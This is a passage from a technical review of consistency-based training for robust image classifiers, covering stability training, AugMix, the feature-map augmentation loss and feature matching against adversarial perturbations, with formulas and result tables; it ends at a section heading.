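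Zheng and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because they expected it to represent many kinds of image damage. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff tested this in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019), using a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes. They divided distortions into a noise group (Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, shrinking and enlarging, and adversarial changes) and a geometric group (rotation and shifted crops). After ordinary training, they trained each network for ten more epochs with either stability training or data augmentation.

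For stability training, Gaussian noise was the best training distortion for every test distortion in the noise group. Data augmentation always worked best when the training and test distortions were the same. After augmentation with shrunken and enlarged images, even the best network's performance on JPEG images was nearly ten per cent below the original network's, whereas stability training did not reduce it. However, training on one group of distortions did not noticeably improve robustness to the other.

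For rotations, Laermann and colleagues also changed the loss to average the KL divergence in both directions. The KL divergence is asymmetric and treats one image as the reference, which suits a pair with one clean and one damaged image, but neither of two rotated views is a natural reference. Averaging improved robustness at every range of rotation they tested.

In *A Self-Supervised Feature Map Augmentation (FMA) Loss and Combined Augmentations Finetuning*, Kapoor, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) could not confirm that training with Gaussian noise gives general robustness. When they reimplemented stability training, it helped only against Gaussian noise and other kinds of noise, such as random black and white pixels, and made the network less robust to blur and to changes in brightness and saturation. They give no figures for this attempt. Laermann and colleagues did not test blur, brightness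 or saturation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) introduces DiGN, a later method that closely resembles stability training but draws a new strength of Gaussian noise at random for each copy, to avoid fitting the network to one level. On CIFAR-10, DiGN raised a DenseNet-121's average accuracy on three other kinds of noise from 59.5 to 90.0 per cent. Over all 18 corruptions tested, average accuracy rose from 75.2 to 85.1 per cent, which implies a rise from about 78 to 84 per cent on the 15 that are not noise. Training with Gaussian noise can therefore also improve accuracy on corruptions other than noise, though much less, and an average may hide losses on individual corruptions, such as those Kapoor and colleagues describe.

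The mathematics of DiGN suggests why the benefit is limited. For weak noise of standard deviation σ, the expected consistency loss is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_k p_k \,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_k \rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the logarithm of a class probability changes as the pixels change, so the loss makes predictions less sensitive to small pixel changes in any direction. A new style changes many pixels by a large amount and in a coordinated way. A classifier can therefore give nearly constant predictions close to the photograph and still give a different prediction for the stylised copy.

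Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also trained a ResNet-18 on the same random noise without the consistency term. The accuracies below are percentages, and the noise tests exclude Gaussian noise.

| Dataset and images | Standard training | Noise, ordinary loss | Noise, consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 60.3 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 75.8 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
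| CIFAR-100, noisy | 30.6 | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 59.1 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| TinyImageNet, noisy | 24.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 |

Most of the robustness comes from the noisy images, and the consistency loss adds 1 to 3 points. It helps more on clean images, where it recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to noise training. But the network with the ordinary loss trained only on noisy images, while the network with the consistency loss had a classification loss on clean ones, so adding clean images to ordinary noise training might recover some of the same accuracy without a consistency term.

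### When the altered images are badly damaged

Kapoor and colleagues compared stability training with augmentation on distortions other than Gaussian noise. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with one of seven distortions at a time and tested it on the same distortion. Accuracy on distorted images rose by an average of 6.4 points with augmentation and 7.1 with stability training.

The difference was much larger on images with five distortions at once. Averaged over clean and distorted tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved by 2.0 points with augmentation and 8.9 with stability training. On the ImageNet subset, the gains were 2.1 and 8.3. These averages depend heavily on two tests with combined distortions. When the seven distortions were tested separately, stability training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2.9 points on average, and augmentation lowered it by about 1.0.

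The combined distortions reduced the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90 per cent to between 30 and 44 per cent, so many of the altered images must have been hard to recognise. Training the network to give such images a definite label may teach it to rely on accidental details. Stability training applies the classification loss only to clean images and can give the distorted copies less weight. A control that trained on labelled distorted copies, with the same weighting, would show how much of stability training's advantage comes from comparing predictions. This distinction also matters for style transfer, because full stylisation can obscure an object too.

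### AugMix and three views of one image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, combined output consistency with much more varied images. Their method makes each altered copy in four steps:

1. It chooses one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them one after another. This sequence is a chain.
2. It applies three separate chains to the original image.
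3. It averages the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
4. It blends this mixture with the original, again with a random weight.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Mixing several short chains gives variety while keeping the copy closer to the original. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast.

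The procedure runs twice, so the network processes three views: the original and two different copies. Call their predictions p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let M be the average of the three. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence from M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1; p_2; p_3) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

Suppose there are two classes and the three predictions are (0.9, 0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Their mean is (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergences of the three predictions from this mean are 0.226, 0 and 0.184. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of these values, about 0.137 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

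The total loss is the classification loss on the original image plus λ times this divergence. If the first class is correct and the prediction for the original is (0.9, 0.1), the classification loss is 0.105. With the usual λ of 12, the consistency term is 1.64, so it makes up most of the loss until the predictions move closer together. Three identical predictions would reduce the consistency term to zero, but the classification loss would rise to 0.51 if they were all (0.6, 0.4) and stay at 0.105 if they were all (0.9, 0.1).

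The KL divergence between two predictions can grow without limit when one assigns almost no probability to a class and the other assigns it a high probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of three predictions is at most the logarithm of 3, about 1.1 nats, so one badly distorted view of an image cannot make the loss arbitrarily large. In the AugMix experiments, three views worked better than two, and a fourth added little.

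Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately with a Wide ResNet on small images. The figures are percentage error rates on corrupted images.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain + consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains + consistency loss | 11.2 | 35.9 |

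With mixed chains, the consistency loss reduced the error by a further 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100. The altered images alone had already produced 88 and 78 per cent of the total improvement, respectively. The comparison may overstate the effect of the loss, because consistency training processes three views of each image and the network trained without the loss may have processed fewer.

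On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and improved its accuracy on clean photographs by 1.5 points. Training on photographs and stylised images gave an error of 73.3. Combining stylised images with AugMix gave 64.9, but accuracy on clean photographs was lower than with standard training. These figures combine the effects of the training images and the consistency loss.

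Hendrycks and colleagues also measured consistency directly on ImageNet-P, a set of short videos in which a photograph gradually changes, for example by becoming brighter. They counted how often the predicted class changed between neighbouring frames, relative to AlexNet. The score fell from 57.2 with standard training to 37.4 with AugMix. Adding stylised images lowered the corruption error but raised this score slightly, to 38.9, so a network can become more accurate on altered images without becoming more consistent.

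Later methods kept this loss. NoisyMix combines it with AugMix, added noise and mixtures of different images. Siedel and colleagues report that NoisyMix was the top-ranked method for corrupted CIFAR images on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in late 2025. Their own method did better, but it used a million generated images, so the comparison does not show whether the loss is still useful.

### Random style transfer with the same loss

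AugMix changes colours and geometry but does not add texture from another picture. In *How to augment your ViTs?*, Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021) replaced AugMix's chains of operations with a style-transfer method called StyleAug. It uses AdaIN to give each training photograph the style of another from the same batch, then averages the stylised image with the original pixel by pixel, with weights close to one half. The three views are the original and two such blends, and the loss and its weight of 12 are the same as in AugMix.

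They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with and without the consistency loss. They did this for StyleAug and other augmentations, including AugMix, random crops and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen simple operations. The table shows the effect of adding the loss across these augmentations.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
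|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on photographs | Higher with some augmentations, lower with others | Higher with all |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | Higher with some augmentations, lower with others | Higher, often by nearly 5 points |
| Shape bias | Usually higher | Much higher |

StyleAug produced the highest shape bias in both architectures. In the vision transformer, StyleAug with the consistency loss also gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images, above that of any ResNet-50 in the study. The ResNet-50 was more accurate on photographs with RandAugment and AugMix, and both did best on corrupted images when combined with the loss. The loss thus raised shape bias in the convolutional network more reliably than it raised robustness.

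Umakantha and colleagues suggest that vision transformers depend more on augmentation because their architecture has fewer built-in assumptions about images. Differences in training may also contribute. Three views of each image take up more memory, so the researchers reduced the batch size from 512 to 200 for the ResNet-50 and from 400 to 150 for the transformer. Networks trained with the consistency loss for the same number of epochs therefore had more than two and a half times as many weight updates.

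The style change was also fairly mild, because averaging a stylised image with its original leaves the photograph's texture visible at about half its contrast. This differs from setting the AdaIN stylisation strength to 0.5, which blends the features before the decoder produces an image. Umakantha and colleagues tested on corruptions and cue-conflict images but not on Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so the results do not show whether the loss helps when a new style fully replaces the old one.

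### Newer tests of the loss itself

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of a consistency loss from that of other parts of training, though neither concerns changes of style. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), the better controlled of the two, tests classifiers of point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in three-dimensional space. It trained ten architectures on rotated, noisy and partly hidden views, either as ordinary augmentation or with an invariance loss, using the same number of views in both cases.

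Average accuracy on corrupted point clouds was 72.1 per cent for the baseline, 72.1 with augmentation alone and 74.0 with the loss. Augmentation alone reduced accuracy by more than 5 points on rotation, shear and three kinds of distortion, while the loss kept it within 1.3 points of the baseline. This is good evidence that a loss can provide a benefit that the altered data alone do not. But one architecture, PointNet++, did better with augmentation alone.

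*EIB-Net* (2026) tests the Jensen-Shannon loss in a detector of AI-generated images. Validation accuracy was 95.6 per cent with the ordinary classification loss, 96.3 per cent with label smoothing, which replaces the definite label with a slightly less certain one, and 97.2 per cent with both label smoothing and the consistency term. Some of the benefit of a combined loss can therefore come from label smoothing, and attributing the whole gain to consistency would overstate its effect.

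### What equal predictions leave open

A network can make the same predictions from different features, because its final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, and different features can give the same sum. Suppose the score for "cat" is the sum of two features and the score for "dog" is always 0. If the features are 3 and 1 on a photograph and 1 and 3 on its altered copy, the score for "cat" is 4 both times. The predictions are identical and the consistency loss is zero, although both features have changed. In a ResNet-50, the final layer turns 2,048 features into 1,000 scores, so the features can vary in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any prediction.

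Zheng and colleagues made a network's predictions more stable without changing how its convolutional feature maps responded to noise. To save computation, they applied stability training only to the final fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged. They report that this worked as well as applying stability training to the whole network from the start.

A change of style can alter a network's features without changing its predictions. This matters when another system, such as an object detector, uses those features, because its final layers may respond to differences that did not affect the classifier's predictions. Training the whole network for consistency can improve the features too. Umakantha and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted new classifiers for pet breeds and satellite images, and the consistency loss usually improved the results in both architectures.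 However, they tested the new classifiers on unaltered images, so the results do not establish that the features stayed the same under a change of style.

A network can also be consistently wrong. If it predicts the same class probabilities for all three views, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero, even if the correct class has a probability of only 0.1. The classification loss discourages such errors on training images but cannot prevent them on new ones. A perfectly consistent network that misclassifies a new photograph makes the same mistake on every altered copy. Studies therefore need to report accuracy on altered images as well as agreement between predictions.

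A network's predictions for an image and an altered version of it should sometimes differ. Hendrycks and colleagues show a picture of a bird whose species appears to change when its colours do. A consistency loss applied to the original and recoloured pictures would train the network to give the same answer for both, and so to ignore the colours that distinguish the two species.

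## Consistency of intermediate features under noise, blur and colour changes

Feature consistency penalises differences between the feature maps or embeddings that a network computes for a clean image and for an altered copy. It is a stricter requirement than output consistency, because equal features in the last layer always give equal predictions, which can also result from different features. It could make a network more robust, but it could also remove features that the network needs.

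### The feature-map augmentation loss

Kapoor and colleagues proposed the feature-map augmentation (FMA) loss alongside their tests of stability training. They argue that every layer should respond similarly to a clean image and an altered copy that shows the same objects. If a channel's output changes when only the noise or brightness changes, its filter is sensitive to that distortion, and the loss penalises this sensitivity directly.

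Write f_ℓ(x) for the feature map of layer ℓ on the clean image x, and f_ℓ(x̃) for the same layer's feature map on the altered copy x̃. With L layers and κ_ℓ activations in layer ℓ, the loss is

$$J_{\mathrm{FMA}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\kappa_\ell} \left\lVert \frac{f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(\tilde{x})}{\overline{f_\ell(x)}} \right\rVert^2$$

The bar stands for the mean of all activations in the clean feature map. The loss divides the difference at each position of each channel by this mean, squares the result, and averages the squares over the layer and then over all layers. Dividing by κ_ℓ stops large layers from dominating the loss. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million activations and its last convolutional layer about 100,000, so a plain sum would include 32 times as many terms from the first layer as from the last convolutional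 layer.

The total loss is

$$J = J_0(x) + \gamma\, J_{\mathrm{FMA}}(x, \tilde{x})$$

where J₀ is the classification loss on the clean image and γ sets the weight of the new term. The altered copy needs no label.

Kapoor and colleagues first trained a VGG-16 on clean images, reaching 89.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.8 per cent on 200 ImageNet classes. They then set the strength of seven distortions so that each lowered this network's accuracy by about ten points. The distortions were higher and lower brightness, higher and lower saturation, Gaussian noise, random black and white pixels, and blur. Removing all colour from CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by only six points, so the saturation tests were not all equally hard. In the second training stage, they fine-tuned the network with the total loss.

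### Scale, shift and constant features

Suppose a layer has only three activations, with values 2, 4 and 6 on the clean image and 3, 4 and 5 on the altered copy. The clean mean is 4, so the normalised differences are −0.25, 0 and 0.25. Their squares add up to 0.125, and dividing by three gives a loss of about 0.042. The following table compares this loss with the unnormalised mean squared difference for four pairs of features.

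| Clean features | Altered features | Mean squared difference | FMA loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.667 | 0.042 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.00667 | 0.042 |
| 12, 14, 16 | 13, 14, 15 | 0.667 | 0.0034 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, all features are ten times smaller. The unnormalised loss falls by a factor of 100, but the network is no more robust, because the next layer can multiply its weights by ten and compute the same output as before. The FMA loss does not change, so training cannot reduce it just by shrinking the features.

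Despite the normalisation, the network could still lower its FMA loss by adding a constant to every feature. In the third row, adding 10 raises the mean to 14 and reduces the loss by a factor of about 12. The next layer can subtract the constant, so the network need not become more robust. Dividing by the standard deviation of the clean features instead of their mean would prevent such a shift from lowering the loss.

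Constant features, as in the last row, give a consistency loss of zero under either formula, even though a network that produces the same features for every image cannot tell the classes apart. Only the classification loss discourages this collapse. With ten equally common classes, a network that cannot distinguish between images has a classification loss of at least 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), whereas a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely unless γ is very large. Partial collapse can happen more easily, because making a channel constant barely increases the classification loss if the training images can be classified without it.

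Contrastive losses address collapse more directly. Supervised contrastive learning, for example, pulls the embeddings of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, so a constant embedding has a high loss. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested this method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on clean images, from 84.8 to 86.2 per cent, and by an average of 0.8 points on corrupted images. The gain on corrupted images may therefore reflect a better classifier in general rather than greater robustness.

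### Results with one distortion and with several

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues used a separate CIFAR-10 network for each distortion. The table gives each network's accuracy on its distortion in per cent.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | Augmentation | Stability training | FMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher brightness | 80.1 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Lower brightness | 80.1 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
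| Higher saturation | 80.5 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Lower saturation | 84.0 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 81.1 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 81.2 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Black and white pixels | 80.7 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 87.5 |

FMA had the highest average gain, 7.3 points, just ahead of stability training with 7.1. On clean images, FMA left accuracy unchanged on average, while stability training raised it by 0.7 points. FMA did slightly better than stability training on the four colour changes and slightly worse on blur and noise.

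The second experiment trained one network for all seven distortions. For the ImageNet subset, making a separate copy of each image for every distortion would have taken an estimated 50 days on one graphics processor. Kapoor and colleagues instead applied five distortions to the same copy, which reduced the estimated augmentation time to 6 days. Because higher and lower brightness would cancel out, they alternated between epochs with brighter, more saturated copies and epochs with darker, less saturated ones, with noise and blur in both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

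| Test images | CIFAR-10, stability training | CIFAR-10, FMA | ImageNet, stability training | ImageNet, FMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.09 | −0.85 | 1.24 | 1.42 |
| Single distortions (average of seven) | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Brighter combination | 29.86 | 29.28 | 39.60 | 36.47 |
| Darker combination | 38.11 | 38.72 | 25.68 | 24.80 |
| Average of all ten tests | 8.86 | 8.94 | 8.27 | 8.04 |

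FMA has the higher average on CIFAR-10, and stability training has the higher average on ImageNet. Both differences are too small to mean much, since each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run and a test set of 10,000 images. Matching every layer therefore gave little improvement over matching the predictions. With combined training, FMA did better than stability training on blur and both kinds of noise on both datasets, the opposite of the result in the first experiment.

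One reason may be that the two losses affect the same weights. A loss on the predictions also changes the earlier layers through backpropagation, and if it makes the predictions stable, it probably makes many of the features that determine them more stable too. Kapoor and colleagues report accuracies but no measurements of how far the features still differed after each kind of training, so their experiments cannot confirm this.

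The tests also covered only the distortions used in training, at the same strengths. A network can learn to cancel these changes without becoming stable under others. *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) uses a similar loss to train networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation. It warns that having similar features under chosen synthetic corruptions does not by itself establish invariance to real images.

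### What matching the first layer rules out

The FMA loss includes the first layer, where its effect is easiest to calculate. Each first-layer filter in VGG-16 computes a weighted sum over a three-by-three block of pixels. A filter that averages the nine pixels of one colour reduces random noise to a third of its strength, but if every pixel becomes brighter by 0.39, the average also rises by 0.39. A filter that subtracts the average of the eight outer pixels from the central one cancels out a uniform change in brightness, but it amplifies the noise by about 6 per cent.

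No filter of this size can remove both changes completely and still give a useful response. A strict loss weakens filters that measure brightness and colour as well as those that detect fine detail. It least weakens filters that compare one side of their patch with the other, because they cancel uniform brightness and average out some of the noise. These filters respond to edges but hardly at all to single specks.

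A deeper network can also handle these distortions by measuring the brightness in one channel and subtracting it from another in a later layer, or by measuring how noisy the image is and then relying less on fine detail. Both strategies require early channels that respond to the distortion, and the FMA loss penalises these channels. A loss applied only to later layers would allow such corrections.

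### Evidence on the choice of layer

Constraining the first layer can nevertheless work well against noise. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, added a penalty on rapid changes within a feature map instead of comparing two images. The penalty is the channel's total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between each activation and its neighbours to the right and below. With a for the activation at row r and column c,

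$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{r,c} \big( |a_{r,c} - a_{r,c+1}| + |a_{r,c} - a_{r+1,c}| \big)$$

Total variation is higher in a feature map full of isolated peaks than in a smooth one. Saikia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes with AugMix and applied the total variation penalty to one layer at a time. The penalty improved robustness to noise and blur most at the first convolutional layer, and the benefit declined gradually with depth.

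With the penalty on the first layer, average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent, but error on clean images rose from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent. Error also rose for fog, brightness and contrast, which change large areas of an image but leave its fine detail mostly intact. Fine-tuning on images with noise and blur, without the penalty, gave lower errors of 32.5 per cent on corrupted images and 13.2 per cent on clean ones. Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because noise and blur are among the tested corruptions.

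A more recent study measured stability across layers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, passed clean and corrupted images through an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18. For each feature z and its corrupted version ẑ, they computed the ratio

$$D = \frac{\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert}$$

where h(x) is the corrupted image. They counted a feature as robust if D stayed below a threshold. The share of robust features was high in the first layer and fell steadily with depth, both for Gaussian noise and for fog. Small changes in the early layers therefore seem to grow as later layers process them.

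To test whether early stability matters, Yang and colleagues switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the first-layer channels, then fitted a new classifier on clean images. Accuracy dropped less from clean to corrupted images when they kept the more stable half. A smaller drop does not necessarily mean higher accuracy on corrupted images, because the drop can also be smaller when a network is less accurate on clean images.

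The study's training method is based on these measurements. During the first epochs, it searches for a set of first-stage filters whose outputs change little under corruption. It keeps the more stable half and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or reordered copies of the stable ones. Training then continues normally, without a consistency loss. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.4, and accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7 to 74.5 per cent. The error also fell with a modern training recipe, from 66.5 to 61.5, while clean accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.5 per cent. In the study's comparison of methods, average accuracy on corrupted images was 39.2 per cent with standard training, 39.8 with the total-variation penalty and 42.7 with the new method. Some of the figures for other methods come from the original publications, so training conditions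 may differ.

For severe distortions, matching features may be the wrong aim at any layer. *ByteAction* (2026), which trains a recognition model on corrupted image files, argues that the gap between clean and corrupted features grows with the damage, which makes the clean features harder to recover. It therefore matches only the predictions for a mildly and a severely corrupted copy. The ImageNet results of Kapoor and colleagues fit this argument, since FMA had a small lead over stability training on single distortions but fell behind it on both combinations of distortions. On CIFAR-10, however, each method did better on one combination.

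These studies do not show which layers the FMA loss should include. The total-variation penalty and the selection of stable filters differ from matching pairs of feature maps, and Kapoor and colleagues matched all layers at once. Applying the loss to one layer at a time and comparing the results would answer this, if the distortions were kept the same and the weight was tuned separately for each layer.

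### The choice of distance

The FMA loss compares the two feature maps position by position, which suits noise, blur and colour changes because they leave objects in place. If the altered copy were shifted or rotated, the loss would penalise a network whose features moved with the object. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison avoids this but ignores changes in layout. *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery* averages in this way, then divides the squared difference between the two feature vectors by their length (1,280 in one branch of its network and 768 in the other). This division balances the branches but, unlike the FMA loss, does not remove the effect of scale.

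Another option is to compare only the relative sizes of the features. Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint*, average each channel over all positions, subtract the mean of these averages and divide by their standard deviation. Three channels with averages 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do channels with averages 3, 4 and 5. A common shift or scaling of the channels does not affect this distance, so the pair that had an FMA loss of 0.042 would have a loss of zero. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the common level contains information about the class.

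Squared differences penalise a few large deviations more than many small ones, while absolute differences weight every unit of deviation equally. Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, found that the choice between them can determine whether apparent robustness holds under a strong attack. Their results appear below with the other tests against adversarial perturbations.

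### Whether the clean features move too

A consistency loss can change the features of the clean image, those of the altered copy or both. Suppose a feature is 2 on the clean image and 3 on the altered copy. If gradients flow through both branches, training raises the first value and lowers the second, and they may meet at 2.5. If the algorithm treats the clean value as a constant, training moves only the altered value, towards 2. Kapoor and colleagues do not state which version they used.

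When gradients flow through the clean branch, they also flow through the mean in the normalisation's denominator, so training can lower the loss by raising all features. Treating the clean features as constants removes this part of the gradient. The clean features can still change, because both images pass through the same filters and an update that changes the altered image's features usually changes the clean ones too. The network can also still reach a loss of zero by producing the same features for every image.

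Comparing the altered image's features with those that a frozen copy of the original network computes from the unaltered image would rule out constant features, since they would not match the target. But the frozen network's features may depend on fine detail that blur has removed from the altered image, in which case training would require the network to reconstruct detail missing from its input.

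### Feature matching against adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations, which an attacker chooses to make the network fail, test feature matching more severely than random noise does. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that increases the classification loss and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of adversarial training, the standard defence.

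| What the method matches | Adversarial images in training | Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Standard adversarial training in the same study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Yes | PGD, 20 steps | 53.0 | 45.9 |
| Class scores across bit planes | No | PGD, 1,000 steps | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| Feature patterns | No | PGD | 65.6 | 50.7 |

The attention maps come from *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Feature Matching* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2020). Each map is a sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, weighted by their influence on the score of the correct class, and shows which parts of the image support that class. Attacks often move the map's peak away from the object, so the loss penalises differences between the maps for the clean and attacked images. The researchers left out the usual rescaling to values between 0 and 1 because it weakened the matching.

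Li, Feng and colleagues also match the scores before the softmax. Doing this alone gave 46.3 per cent, only 0.4 points more than adversarial training, and adding the attention maps gave another 6.7 points. This gain is better evidence for matching inside the network than the FMA experiments provide. They tested on only 1,000 images, but a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance. They also tried matching whole feature maps in one or several layers and judged this less effective, mainly from plots of the loss around two test images. An earlier layer, conv4_3, gave slightly higher accuracy under attack than the last convolutional layer but much lower accuracy on clean images.

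The bit-plane method of Addepalli and colleagues makes a coarse copy of each image by removing the five lowest of the eight bits that encode each pixel value. It applies the consistency loss to the scores before the softmax rather than to intermediate feature maps. Accuracy under attack was 34.4 per cent, compared with zero for ordinary training, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92.3 to 82.4 per cent. Each epoch took about a quarter as long as in adversarial training. Replacing the coarse copies with randomly noised ones still gave 31.9 per cent accuracy under attack, so most of the benefit does not depend on bit planes.

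A variant with absolute instead of squared differences had an accuracy of 92.1 per cent on clean images and 35.9 per cent under the same attack, both higher than with squared differences. But its accuracy under attack fell from 37.5 to 24.8 per cent when the researchers started a 500-step attack from 100 random points around each of 1,000 images. Training had made the network's gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the weak points, an effect called gradient masking. With squared differences, 1,000 restarts of a 50-step attack lowered accuracy only from 35.6 to 34.9 per cent.

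Hu and colleagues report the highest accuracy in the table, without training on attacked images. They add random noise to the input, switch off randomly chosen channels, and match the pattern of relative feature sizes to a learned pattern for the correct class. In a VGG-16, accuracy under attack was 2.8 per cent with pattern matching alone, 0.1 per cent with random noise alone, 17.6 per cent with switching off channels alone, and 74.4 per cent with all three. Their explanation is that a network already produces the right patterns on undisturbed features, so matching helps only when noise and missing channels make the task harder.

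There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. When Hu and colleagues replaced their channel selection with dropout, which does the same thing but also multiplies the remaining features by a constant, accuracy under attack fell from 74.4 to 3.1 per cent. Comparing relative sizes should largely cancel such a constant, so a drop this large is surprising. They also attribute the 74.4 per cent to two different kinds of attack in different parts of the study. Under AutoPGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, the larger network in the table scored 62.8 per cent, slightly below the 63.4 per cent of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Hu and colleagues checked for gradient masking, for instance by confirming that attacks with access to the network did more damage than attacks without it, but the main paper does not include AutoAttack, the standard combination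 of several attacks, which would be a more convincing test.

In their comparison, deep layers worked better than early ones. When they added the constraint to VGG-16 starting from the first layer, accuracy under attack began to rise only at about the seventh insertion. When they started from the last layer, it rose immediately, then tended to fall as they included the early layers. For noise and blur, Saikia and colleagues got the best results at the first layer. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the best layer may well depend on the kind of change. Style changes differ from both attacks and noise or blur because they are large and introduce new patterns.

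### When texture identifies the class

Consistency can reduce accuracy when the alteration removes evidence about the class. Suppose two fabrics have the same colour and outline, but one has a fine weave and the other is smooth. Blurring the image of the woven fabric makes it identical to the image of the smooth one. A network with perfect feature consistency gives the woven fabric the same features before and after blurring, so it must give both fabrics the same features even in sharp photographs. If the two classes are equally common, it can classify at most half the images correctly.

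Output consistency and feature consistency cause the same classification errors, such as confusing bird species that differ only in colour. However, output consistency can leave information about colour or weave in the intermediate features, where another classifier could still use it. Feature consistency at every layer removes this information from the whole network.

The consistency loss only penalises differences, and the classification loss counteracts it when the labels depend on texture. The weight γ and the strength of the distortion determine the balance between the two. Mild blur that leaves the weave visible does not force the network to give the two fabrics similar features, but severe blur may. If a distortion is strong enough to lower an existing network's accuracy by ten points, as in the FMA experiments, it may have removed the evidence, or the network may have failed to use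 what remains. Training a separate network on the distorted images alone would help to distinguish these cases. If that network can tell the two fabrics apart, some of the evidence is still there.

The effect on clean accuracy varies. The total-variation penalty raised clean error by 3.0 points for ResNet-18 and 2.9 for DenseNet-121, but slightly reduced it for the small network MNasNet. Yang and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between accuracy on clean and corrupted images, and suggest that stabilising some features may suppress others that help on clean images. But their method raised the clean accuracy of VGG-19 from 73.9 to 75.9 per cent. FMA with combined distortions lowered clean accuracy by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.42 on the ImageNet subset. These averages do not show whether classes with a distinctive texture lost accuracy while others gained. Clean accuracy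 is likely to fall more on satellite images, where ordinary networks rely heavily on texture.

A second network can preserve evidence that a network trained to resist noise and blur may discard. Saikia and colleagues averaged the predictions of one network trained to resist noise and blur and another trained on contrast changes. On 100 ImageNet classes, this pair had a corruption error of 25.9 per cent, compared with 29.0 per cent for two networks that were both trained on noise, blur and contrast changes, without the total-variation penalty. The specialised pair's clean error was slightly higher, at 11.7 per cent against 11.0. On all of ImageNet, it again had a lower corruption error than two identically trained networks, 47.9 against 51.9 on the AlexNet-relative scale. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, its error was only slightly lower, at 51.6 per cent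 against 52.3.

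## Consistency of features between photographs and their stylised copies

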